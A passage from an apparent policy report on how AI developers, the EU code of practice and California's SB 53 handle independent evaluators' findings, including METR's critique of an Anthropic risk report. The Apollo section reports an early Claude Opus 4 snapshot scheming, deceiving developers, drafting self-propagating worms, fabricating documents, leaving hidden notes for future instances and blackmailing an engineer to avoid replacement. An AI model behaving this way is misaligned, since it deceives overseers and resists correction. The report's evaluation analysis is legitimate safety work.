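The June framework makes firmer commitments about xAI's own work. xAI will carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The December version allowed that a model's benefits might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. But the June framework doesn't say who makes the judgement, and it drops the earlier version's numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

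Outsiders could still contribute through the expert interviews and panels that xAI uses to gather information, or through the "human expert red-teaming" that it uses to check its test results, though these experts could be its own staff. If xAI has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting a risk have "materially changed", it "may" run a smaller evaluation. An outside finding could provide that reason, but xAI would not have to run the evaluation.

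xAI promises more if a third party reports a critical incident or an imminent threat. "Risk owners", staff responsible for particular risks, monitor for such cases, and xAI will investigate the causes and take action "if necessary". It doesn't promise to tell the third party what it found.

The company's next major release did not make up for the missing commitments. Forkast reported that SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without a model card and that the only benchmark results at launch were the company's own, because no independent evaluation existed. One may have been done since.

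### Signatories without a framework

Six signatories of the Seoul commitments still had no framework in December 2025. IBM had not published one when METR compiled its list in March 2025, but it had summarised its existing AI governance practices. An evaluator with a finding about one of these companies' models would have to rely on the law, a contract or the company's goodwill to get the company to address it.

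## Three outside findings and what the companies did with them

None of the seven companies commits in its framework to answering outside evaluators, but some answer anyway. In 2026, METR criticised an argument in one of Anthropic's risk reports. In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and outside assessors recommended changes to OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss. In each case, the company or the outsiders published at least part of what happened to the finding.

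### Anthropic's case on automated research

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February, the first under version 3 of its policy. A five-page section covers the danger that AI models automate so much research and development that technology advances too fast to control. Anthropic worries that an authoritarian government could gain a lasting lead this way, or that models with dangerous goals could turn new technology against people. It considers this the threat most likely to transform the world, but rated the current risk "very low".

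Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so, and that this was enough on its own to rate the risk low for the time being. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as robotics, energy and cyberwarfare, because it understands AI research best.

Anthropic offered five pieces of evidence:

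| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| Internal tests of improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum score on most tasks |
| Internal tests based on scaled-down research projects | Scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 below which Anthropic would rule out a match for an entry-level researcher |
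| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None" believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher |
| Tracking how fast successive models improve | Progress roughly steady over the past year, stated with "low confidence" |

The two sets of internal tests had become too easy to provide much reassurance, so the case rested mainly on the survey. Anthropic asked staff whether better tools and supporting software could, within three months, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Respondents thought the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities.

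### METR's objections

METR began its review on 6 March 2026. Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring of research progress, and the survey questions. The team could discuss this material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also used evidence from its earlier review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. METR ran no new tests of the model for the review, though it had already measured how well Opus 4.6 completes long software tasks.

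METR's first complaint was about the proxy, which relied on Anthropic's unsupported assumption that models would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in several fields.

It also objected that models could speed up AI progress greatly without automating all of it. If AI systems did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction, progress could still accelerate enough to cause the harms Anthropic feared.

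This objection is hard to answer because Anthropic's own standard covers both possibilities. The industry recommendations it quotes at the end of the section apply to models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet this threshold, but its argument addressed almost only full automation. Staff in the survey estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. If the median was accurate, the model had doubled people's output even though it was far from able to replace them.

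METR doubted that staff could make such estimates accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers from surveys on the subject. It was especially sceptical of respondents who had spent little time with the model, since they had to judge what the model could do with the best possible support.

The survey's design made matters worse, because the lowest answer staff could give on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had believed the chance was 40%, which would hardly justify calling the risk very low, Anthropic would have got the same result as if they had all believed it was 1%.

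Five of the 16 initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so someone who had underestimated the model had no similar chance to reconsider. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model fell under ASL-4, a stricter safety level. METR thought this could have nudged them towards answers that ruled out ASL-4.

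One of the five never directly answered the key question. Anthropic still wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, counting the missing answer as a no. METR proposed a more accurate description, in which fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. The public had also used the model for months without any credible account of it substantially automating a dangerous kind of research.

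This affected how METR graded its objections. It called several "significant", meaning that they created real uncertainty without overturning the conclusion, and none "critical". Without the outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and called some objections critical if the answers had been unsatisfactory. A reader who looked only at the grades could easily miss how poor METR thought the report's own evidence was.

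Months of uneventful public use can support a judgement about a model already on sale, but not a decision about whether to release a new one, and never a judgement about a model that stays inside the company. The February report did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that followed Opus 4.6, and METR warned that its own review did not cover that model either.

### Two expected corrections

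Anthropic received a draft list of METR's disagreements on 25 March and a draft of the full review on 14 April. On 27 April, METR sent two finished versions of the review. The original assessed the report as it stood, and the updated version accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response. METR published both on 8 May, more than six weeks after Anthropic had first seen the objections, and recommended that readers refer to the original. In March, METR had likewise reviewed both the published text of the sabotage report and a revised one.

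The expected changes were small. Anthropic would make clear that one respondent had not directly answered the question. It would also describe the software improvements in the survey question as "modest", as the question shown to staff had done but the report had not. METR removed the two objections that these changes addressed from its updated review. It kept the other seven, including four that it considered significant, and still judged the evidence inadequate.

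It is unclear whether Anthropic made the two corrections, and METR published no reply from Anthropic to the other seven objections. Anthropic may have accepted some of them and planned to do better next time, or rejected them for good reasons. Outsiders have to guess, because the closest thing to a record of how Anthropic handled the objections is METR's own appendix on the differences between its two versions.

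Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of METR's review, because the process was still a pilot. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed the text for sensitive information too, but it used neither power. METR was free throughout to say that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders might have noticed if no review appeared. In future, METR wanted to limit the company's control to redactions.

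### A voluntary review of one section

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February did not require this review, but Anthropic gave its critics private evidence and let them publish a damaging conclusion.

METR reviewed only one of the report's four categories of catastrophic risk and did not examine the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. In the section on known weapons, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that these filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models. METR was working on its review while the filters were off. An outside reviewer of the weapons sections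 might have asked where the filters did not apply, but a reviewer who read only the company's documents could also have missed the gap.

### What changed in later reports

The August 2026 report contained more of the kind of evidence METR had asked for. In the spring, Anthropic had privately sent METR results from a general index of model capabilities. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it was publishing index scores and figures on how well its models could substitute for its researchers. On the substitution test, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic's public figure for the acceleration of its research, "less than a factor of 2", is also directly relevant to METR's objection that acceleration could be dangerous before full automation.

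These changes fit METR's recommendations, but Anthropic had other reasons to make them. Its old tests had stopped being informative, and its policy has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress. Without a reply from Anthropic to each recommendation, readers can't tell how much METR influenced the changes.

The new measures did not settle how capable Model 2 was. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the capability index, which Mowshowitz equated to about a month of progress, but the substitution test suggested a much bigger improvement. He guessed that the index understated the model's capability because Anthropic had built the model for internal work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer captured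 improvements in its models.

Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so there would be no months of public use without incident, the evidence that had persuaded METR in the spring. METR's criticism therefore matters more than it seemed to in May, when METR could disagree with the argument and still accept the conclusion.

In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low and wrote that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". METR had tested a new model, so its findings did not resolve the objections to the February argument. By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated research.

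### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic contracted Apollo Research to test a version of Claude Opus 4 saved partway through development. According to Quartz, Apollo found it "clearly capable of in-context scheming" and much more proactive in trying to subvert its developers than past models. Fortune (2025) reported that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quoted Apollo's examples, which included attempts to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future instances of the model.

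Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe when it schemed. But the snapshot deceived so often when deception would help it that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it publicly or internally.

Evaluators rarely advise against deployment. Most report a score or a successful attack and leave the company to work out what it means for a release. A company can accept a bad score and still argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. But if an evaluator advises against deployment, the company has to change the model, abandon it or openly overrule the advice.

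Anthropic changed the model. It reported Apollo's advice and explained its response in the system card it published with the finished version in May 2025, which included its first detailed assessment of whether a model might be misaligned. Anthropic wrote that Apollo's results largely matched what its own staff had seen in the snapshot. It believed the behaviour was "largely but not entirely" due to a known fault that it had not yet corrected when Apollo tested the snapshot. The snapshot obeyed harmful instructions far too readily when they appeared in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation begins.

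Anthropic's answer was serious because it accepted the observation, offered a cause and explained how the tested version differed from the one it was releasing. It could easily have dismissed the result as artificial, since tests for scheming often put a model in contrived situations. Anthropic's own best-known test of Opus 4 was also contrived. In it, the model learned from fictional emails that it was about to be replaced and sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. Quartz noted that Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement.

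The weak point is the phrase "not entirely", because any scheming with a different cause would not necessarily disappear when the model became less obedient to harmful prompts. The obvious check was for Apollo to repeat its tests on the finished model, but Anthropic did not commission this and relied on its own testing to conclude that the final version was safe to release. Repeat tests may have been hard to fit in before the launch, but Anthropic could have arranged them afterwards and published the results.

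Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, not in response to Apollo's finding. The safeguards were mainly meant to prevent the theft of the model and its use in making chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic discussed Apollo's assessment in the system card, so it must have received the assessment before the launch, but it is unclear how long before. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's staff had used the snapshot for their own work. This matters because Apollo had also advised against internal deployment, and a deceptive model with access to a company's systems can do damage even if it is never released to customers.

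Anthropic went well beyond its written commitments when it reported Apollo's advice not to deploy the model. The policy then in force, version 2.2, did not require Anthropic to publish or answer that advice. It called for outside experts' input on assessments of capabilities and safeguards, while Apollo's main concern was how readily the model would deceive.

### The review of OpenAI's worst-case tests

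Before releasing the downloadable model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach the High threshold for biology or cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Filters on OpenAI's servers would be of little use against such a retrained model, because users could run it on their own computers.

A low score in OpenAI's worst-case tests might only have meant that its staff had not tried hard enough to make the model dangerous. OpenAI asked outside assessors to look for this kind of weakness and showed them details of the retraining and records of the model's attempts at the test tasks ("rollouts").

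The assessors reviewed the experiment but did not repeat it. They could point out that a test was too easy or that OpenAI had left out a promising method, but they could not show how dangerous the model would have looked in a better experiment. For that, they needed OpenAI to run the experiment and report the result. They therefore depended on OpenAI more than Apollo depended on Anthropic, because Apollo could observe its snapshot directly.

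OpenAI changed the final retraining process in response to the recommendations. It also comes closest to properly recording what it did with each recommendation, in the gpt-oss system card and a research paper, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. An assessor can look up a particular suggestion and see how OpenAI responded, which METR could not do for its seven remaining objections to Anthropic's report. OpenAI's later post on external testing does not give the number of recommendations or an example of one it declined, so readers need the two technical documents to judge whether it rejected anything important.

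OpenAI does not say whether the assessors agreed that it had closed the gaps they found. Anyone can see whether OpenAI added a missing explanation to a paper, but other recommendations need the assessors' confirmation. For example, if an assessor thought the retraining was too weak, OpenAI could have strengthened it and still fallen short of what a determined attacker would achieve.

### Whether the assessors could object in public

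An assessor unhappy with OpenAI's answer might have found it hard to say so, because OpenAI approves what its testers publish. One of the illustrative contract excerpts OpenAI has published also treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including work the tester produced with them.

Another, more generous excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. If the gpt-oss assessors worked under that term, they could have tested the public model after its release and published what they found. But the assessors had helped to examine versions that OpenAI had deliberately made dangerous and, with good reason, did not release. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI's description of the most important tests.

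The Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to answer the assessors. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it hoped to use the same kind of review in other cases where outsiders cannot easily run the tests, but it has not made this a rule.

### Better than the promises, except on checking

In all three cases, the companies did more than their frameworks required, which is to their credit. Anthropic did not have to let METR criticise its report or tell the public that Apollo had advised against deployment, and OpenAI did not have to explain why it rejected recommendations. These cases also weaken the argument that committing to such steps would be impractical, since companies have already given reasoned public answers without obvious harm to their business or to security.

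Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, lets outside reviewers of a Risk Report publish anything except confidential information. METR had less freedom, because Anthropic held a general veto over what it published. Anthropic did not break a promise, since METR's review was a voluntary pilot, but a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may write more cautiously.

The outside findings led to the most change when the work was still unfinished. Anthropic could correct the Opus 4 snapshot before release, and OpenAI could improve its experiment before publishing the weights. METR was reviewing a published argument about a model already in use, and it expected changes only to that report's wording. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a company responding to a late finding has to reopen a decision it has already defended in public, while an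 early finding may only add a task.

The most consistent weakness was the lack of outside confirmation that the companies' changes had fixed the problems. METR came closest to providing it, because it described the corrections it expected and promised another review if the final changes affected its opinions. Apollo did not retest the finished Opus 4, and OpenAI did not report that its assessors had approved the fixes to its tests. In each case, the company could have asked the same outsiders whether the change had dealt with their objection.

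These cases probably also make ordinary practice look better than it is, because the companies chose to invite the outsiders and allowed the findings to become public.

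## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to involve outsiders in all three of those cases. A company that follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must usually have outsiders test a new frontier model before release. It must also send any reports they write to a regulator, but it does not have to respond to the reports.

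### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such risk comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

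The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts appointed by the European Commission published in July 2025. The chapter sets out one way for providers to meet their duties under Article 55, which does not mention outside evaluators.

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and following the code does not conclusively prove it. A company that breaches the code therefore does not automatically breach the Act, but a signatory that ignored part of the code would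 need another way to prove that it had met its legal duties.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the European Commission's list of signatories. Article 55 still applies to them if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, but they have not promised to use outside evaluators. The Commission may still expect something similar from them. In *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, the Commission's AI Office called external evaluators "a key element" of assessing and reducing systemic risk under Article 55.

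The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also lists model recalls among the possible enforcement actions. Models released before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

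### Outside testing before release

Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory carries out a full assessment of each systemic risk. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and people losing control of the model. Unless one of two exceptions applies, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" for each risk, so an external test of a model's biological knowledge would not cover loss of control.

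The code is firmer than any of the companies' frameworks on the first of the five questions, whether a company must obtain outside assessment, because a planned release is enough to trigger the duty.

The external evaluators must also run their own evaluations. A review of the company's own testing, like the one OpenAI arranged for gpt-oss, would not satisfy this rule by itself. The rule also does not cover a reviewer like METR, which objected to an argument in Anthropic's February report. For that kind of work, the code only calls for someone at the company to give the board or a similar body "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" about its risk management.

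A signatory repeats the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting a risk has been "materially undermined", and normally every six months for its most capable models. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, which may include the outside tests. Quicker tests during development do not have to involve outsiders. The code seems never to require outsiders to test a model that a company keeps for its own use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because the first compulsory full assessment comes before a release.

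### Two exceptions

A company can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions have to hold:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference between the models, for example in their design or safeguards, that could be expected to materially raise the risk.

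This exception mostly helps with smaller versions of a new flagship. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them. This makes sense because repeating every test on a weaker model would waste evaluators' time. A new flagship will rarely qualify, since it is usually more capable than its predecessors.

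The weak point is that no outsider needs to have tested the reference model. A company may use any model released before the chapter was published, as long as it knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 could in principle serve as a reference, although Apollo tested only an early snapshot of it. If a later finding discredits a reference model, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

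The second exception applies when a company fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. If it still has no evaluator, it may go ahead, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators also need time to do their work, and the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A company that wants to release a model on 1 March 2027 should therefore open its call by about 4 January, or earlier if it needs time to negotiate a contract. A company that began looking for evaluators a week before launch could hardly claim the exception.

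The exception does not distinguish between a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator and one whose terms no evaluator will accept. If the only qualified laboratory turned down the work because the contract was too restrictive, the company could argue that it had tried and failed to find an evaluator. It would have to justify that claim to the AI Office, which could disagree.

### Who qualifies, and what they can see

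Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and appropriate information security. They must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. They must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, and be free from its control when they reach their conclusions.

As written, this is stricter than the "depend entirely" test in Anthropic's policy. But the code does not specify at what point payment makes an evaluator dependent. An evaluator that earned a tenth of its income from OpenAI would be in a very different position from one that earned nearly all of it from OpenAI.

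The AI Office is trying to settle such cases with a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence, which would make it harder for a company to pick a friendly evaluator or reject every candidate as unqualified. The office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. They suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence, and some raised concerns. The office published its answers in October but cautioned that its views may change.

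Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning, its internal numerical states, relevant training data, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not store or analyse evaluators' test runs unless the evaluators expressly permit it, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the same test.

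The company either describes this access to the AI Office or arranges for the evaluators to describe it directly, and it chooses which. The second option is better because the AI Office would hear about poor access from the people who had to work with it.

### Testing and publishing after release

Once a model is on the market, the signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version available, any written reasoning it produces, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory must also publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt.

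Companies may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, either legally, such as by suing them, or technically, such as by closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

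That procedure must not let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is a reasonable time to repair a filter, and the researcher can ordinarily publish afterwards even if the company has not repaired it. Anthropic's general veto over METR's review had no time limit.

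The code is less clear about who gets this protection. The rule is part of the measure on monitoring after release, so it may not cover evaluators who tested the model before release. The closest equivalent for them is a clause on reports to the AI Office, under which evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". The rule may also not cover a researcher who found a flaw as an ordinary user and never applied for access. The code's definition of "independent external" is broad enough to include such a researcher, but the surrounding text is about evaluators the company has selected.

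### What the AI Office receives

The second question is who receives a finding, and when. Outside the company, the answer is the AI Office. In a document called the Model Report, a signatory describes a model's risks and safeguards and explains why it is going ahead. The Model Report has to include:

- any available reports by the outside evaluators, and by outsiders who reviewed the company's security;
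- the company's reasons for choosing those evaluators, or a justification if none took part;
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- an explanation of "whether and how" the evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed.

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A company that complied could not leave out an alarming result simply because it disagreed with it. However, the company passes on the evaluators' own reports only if they are "available" and only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If an evaluator presented her findings in a call and never wrote them up, there would be no report to attach. Her results should still appear among the relevant test results, but in the company's words.

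The Model Report is normally due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must explain how the evaluators' input informed the decision, but it does not have to include their reports. The AI Office might therefore have only the company's account of an outside finding for up to three weeks after release.

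The code is vaguer about who inside the company receives the finding. Signatories must define who oversees, manages, monitors and provides assurance about systemic risk. Ways to satisfy this rule include giving a board committee the oversight role and putting an executive who does not run research or product development in charge of risk assessments. But the code does not give anyone the specific job of taking an evaluator's warning to the person who approves the release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has since provided a detailed checklist for allocating these responsibilities.

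### How much a finding counts

The company may proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. In deciding this, it must take its evaluation results into account, including those from outsiders, and add a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to draw out the model's full abilities. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards, and assess the risks again. An outside finding can therefore block a release only if the company concludes from it that the risks are unacceptable.

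Suppose an outside laboratory finds that a new model helps beginners through a difficult step in making a pathogen, but the model's developer thinks the test was unrealistic. The developer has to disclose the result to the AI Office, attach the laboratory's report and explain how the result informed its decision. It could say that it gave the result little weight because real laboratory work is harder than the test. The code does not set a minimum weight for outside results or require the developer to get a second opinion.

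Signatories must also have a Safety and Security Framework, the code's name for a frontier safety framework, in which they describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from outsiders, including governments, influences decisions to proceed with a model. Like "if at all" in the Seoul commitments, "whether" lets a company answer that outsiders have no influence. This may help explain why OpenAI could say only that it "may" consult external experts in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for the code.

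The clause also excludes the results of independent external evaluations. A company must explain in the Model Report how it used those results in a particular decision, but it does not have to include a commitment in its framework to a process for handling them. An evaluator therefore cannot look up in advance who will read her warning or what the company would do if those readers agreed with it.

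The AI Office does not approve releases, so it does not weigh the finding before launch. It can weigh it afterwards, when judging whether the company has complied with the Act. In the hypothetical case, its staff could read the laboratory's report alongside the company's explanation and ask for more information. If the reply did not give them enough, they could evaluate the model themselves under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. They could then require the company to act.

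The code does not oblige the AI Office to examine every finding it receives, and it is uncertain whether the office has the capacity to do so. When the chapter appeared, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). The Commission has since appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on systemic risks and evaluation methods (The Brussels Times, *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*).

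### No reply to the evaluator

A signatory can do all of this without replying to the evaluator. It sends the AI Office its explanation of how outside input informed the decision, and the code gives the evaluator no right to see that explanation.

The code requires a company to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it does not have to include the evaluators' conclusions or the company's reasons for disagreeing with them.

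Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. This is the closest the code comes to requiring companies to record how they handled an external finding. But a company might not consider the rejection of one finding a key decision, and the record could stay in its files unless the AI Office asked for it.

If a finding materially undermines the company's case for accepting a risk, the company must update the Model Report within a reasonable time and list the changes and the reasons for them. The AI Office receives the update within five business days of its approval. However, the company decides whether a finding is serious enough to require an update, and it does not have to ask the evaluator whether a fix worked.

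The code sets much stricter rules for serious incidents than for evaluators' findings. A company must normally report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's involvement. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The glossary's definition of "resolved" requires, among other things, that the company has taken corrective measures. The code doesn't require a company to track an evaluator's warning that a harmful attack is possible in this way, though a slower version of the procedure could have worked for such findings.

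### The first requests and guidance

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent AI companies requests for information. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Such a request must warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a company that exaggerated how much outside testing it had arranged would risk a fine.

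The Commission has not named the recipients of its requests. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq links that number to separate requests about copyright and training data. The requests do not mean any company broke the rules, and the Commission does not appear to have since announced a fine or an order over external evaluation.

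The AI Office has also begun to interpret the rules on monitoring after release, which it discussed with signatories on 17 July at a meeting of a joint taskforce that it chairs. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, it took the view that companies may rely on marginal risk, a comparison with other developers' models, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Anthropic and Google both allow this comparison in their frameworks. The AI Office's interpretation would make it harder for companies to use the comparison in Europe as a reason for accepting a weakness that an outsider had found.

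More guidance may follow, since the AI Office is seeking experts for a workshop on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Mätzler reports that the office has also launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. An evaluator might be able to use the complaint tool if a company ignored her finding, but the code would still not require the company to reply to her.

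## California's SB 53 and the state laws on audits

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, does not require outside testing. It requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework that describes how they use third parties, and the state can fine them for departing from it. A company whose framework promises little about outside findings therefore has few obligations under the law concerning them.

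### Who is covered

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later training, so a developer can pass the threshold by further training an existing model.

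A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these companies have to publish a framework or say anything about third-party evaluators. A start-up with an equally powerful model and revenue of $400 million must still publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

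The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

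### A duty to describe

A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. The fifth is "Using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of safeguards against them. Others include setting capability thresholds, responding to incidents, and reviewing whether safeguards are adequate before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

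Under SB 53, a company can describe its approach to outside assessment without committing to any. Writing that it consults outsiders when it thinks they would help would probably be enough. The act sets no minimum number of outside tests and doesn't specify which models need them, though one could argue that a company has to use third parties before it can describe how it uses them. The framework also doesn't have to explain who receives an outside finding or how the company responds to it.

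The same difference appears in the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could meet the last requirement by writing that two outside laboratories spent three weeks testing the model for biological risks. It could also comply by stating that no outsiders took part, if that were the case.

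The evaluators' conclusions may have to appear elsewhere in the report. If a company's framework makes outside tests part of its risk assessment, their results belong in the summary of that assessment. But the company writes the summary and could combine an outside laboratory's result with its own without mentioning that they conflicted. The EU code, by contrast, requires signatories to send the AI Office the evaluators' own reports, if available.

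Under SB 53, giving a third party access to a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company can bring in testers months before launch without first publishing the transparency report.

A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential, and the act does not require them to mention outside evaluators. An earlier draft would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

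### What gives the law force

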